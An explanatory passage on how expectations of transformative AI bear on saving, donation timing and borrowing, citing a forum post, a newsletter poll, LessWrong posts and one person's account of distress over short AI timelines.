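A donor who invests $1,000 for ten years at 2.78% above inflation will have $1,315 to give. A 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the expected amount to $1,184. If a dollar will do as much good then as it does now, the donor should wait. For many causes, a dollar may do less good later, because the most urgent needs may already have been met or the people who needed help may have died.

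Donations meant to make AI safer have to arrive before the dangerous systems do. If there is a 50% chance that those systems arrive within the ten years, the expected amount that comes in time is only $658. Waiting then makes sense only if a dollar given later does at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given now. That is possible, since researchers may understand the problem better by then, but someone who expects the systems soon should generally give early. A donor who is unsure of the date can give part of the money now and save the rest.

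In a forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that low interest rates meant either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on good causes immediately. That opportunity has shrunk as rates have risen, and private donors usually pay more to borrow than the government does. They would also have to repay the loan if AI arrived later than they expected.

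### How people cope with high estimates

Most people do not seem to have changed their plans. After Musk's prediction, Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, 94% of the roughly 200 who replied said they would keep saving. The readers chose whether to answer, so the poll is weak evidence about the wider public.

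Even people with high estimates often keep saving. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, argues that a consistent believer would spend more now and put a lot of time and money into whatever might prevent the catastrophe. According to the post, many publicly visible believers do work on or fund prevention. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so believers can gain personally only by spending early, which leaves them worse off if the forecast is wrong.

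Expecting advanced AI soon can cause severe distress. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person describes seeking counselling after their expected date for advanced AI moved about 20 years closer within a few months. They compared the change to "receiving a terminal diagnosis" and said antidepressants had helped. They still save for retirement, but they spend more freely, hold more parties, donate only to reducing existential risk and have moved into work on AI.

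Neither this one person's account nor Mother Jones's 2026 report of growing alarm in the AI safety community shows how common such distress is. But the person's choices make sense under a wide range of forecasts. They would have some savings if the future turned out normal, and would have spent more time with the people they love if it did not.
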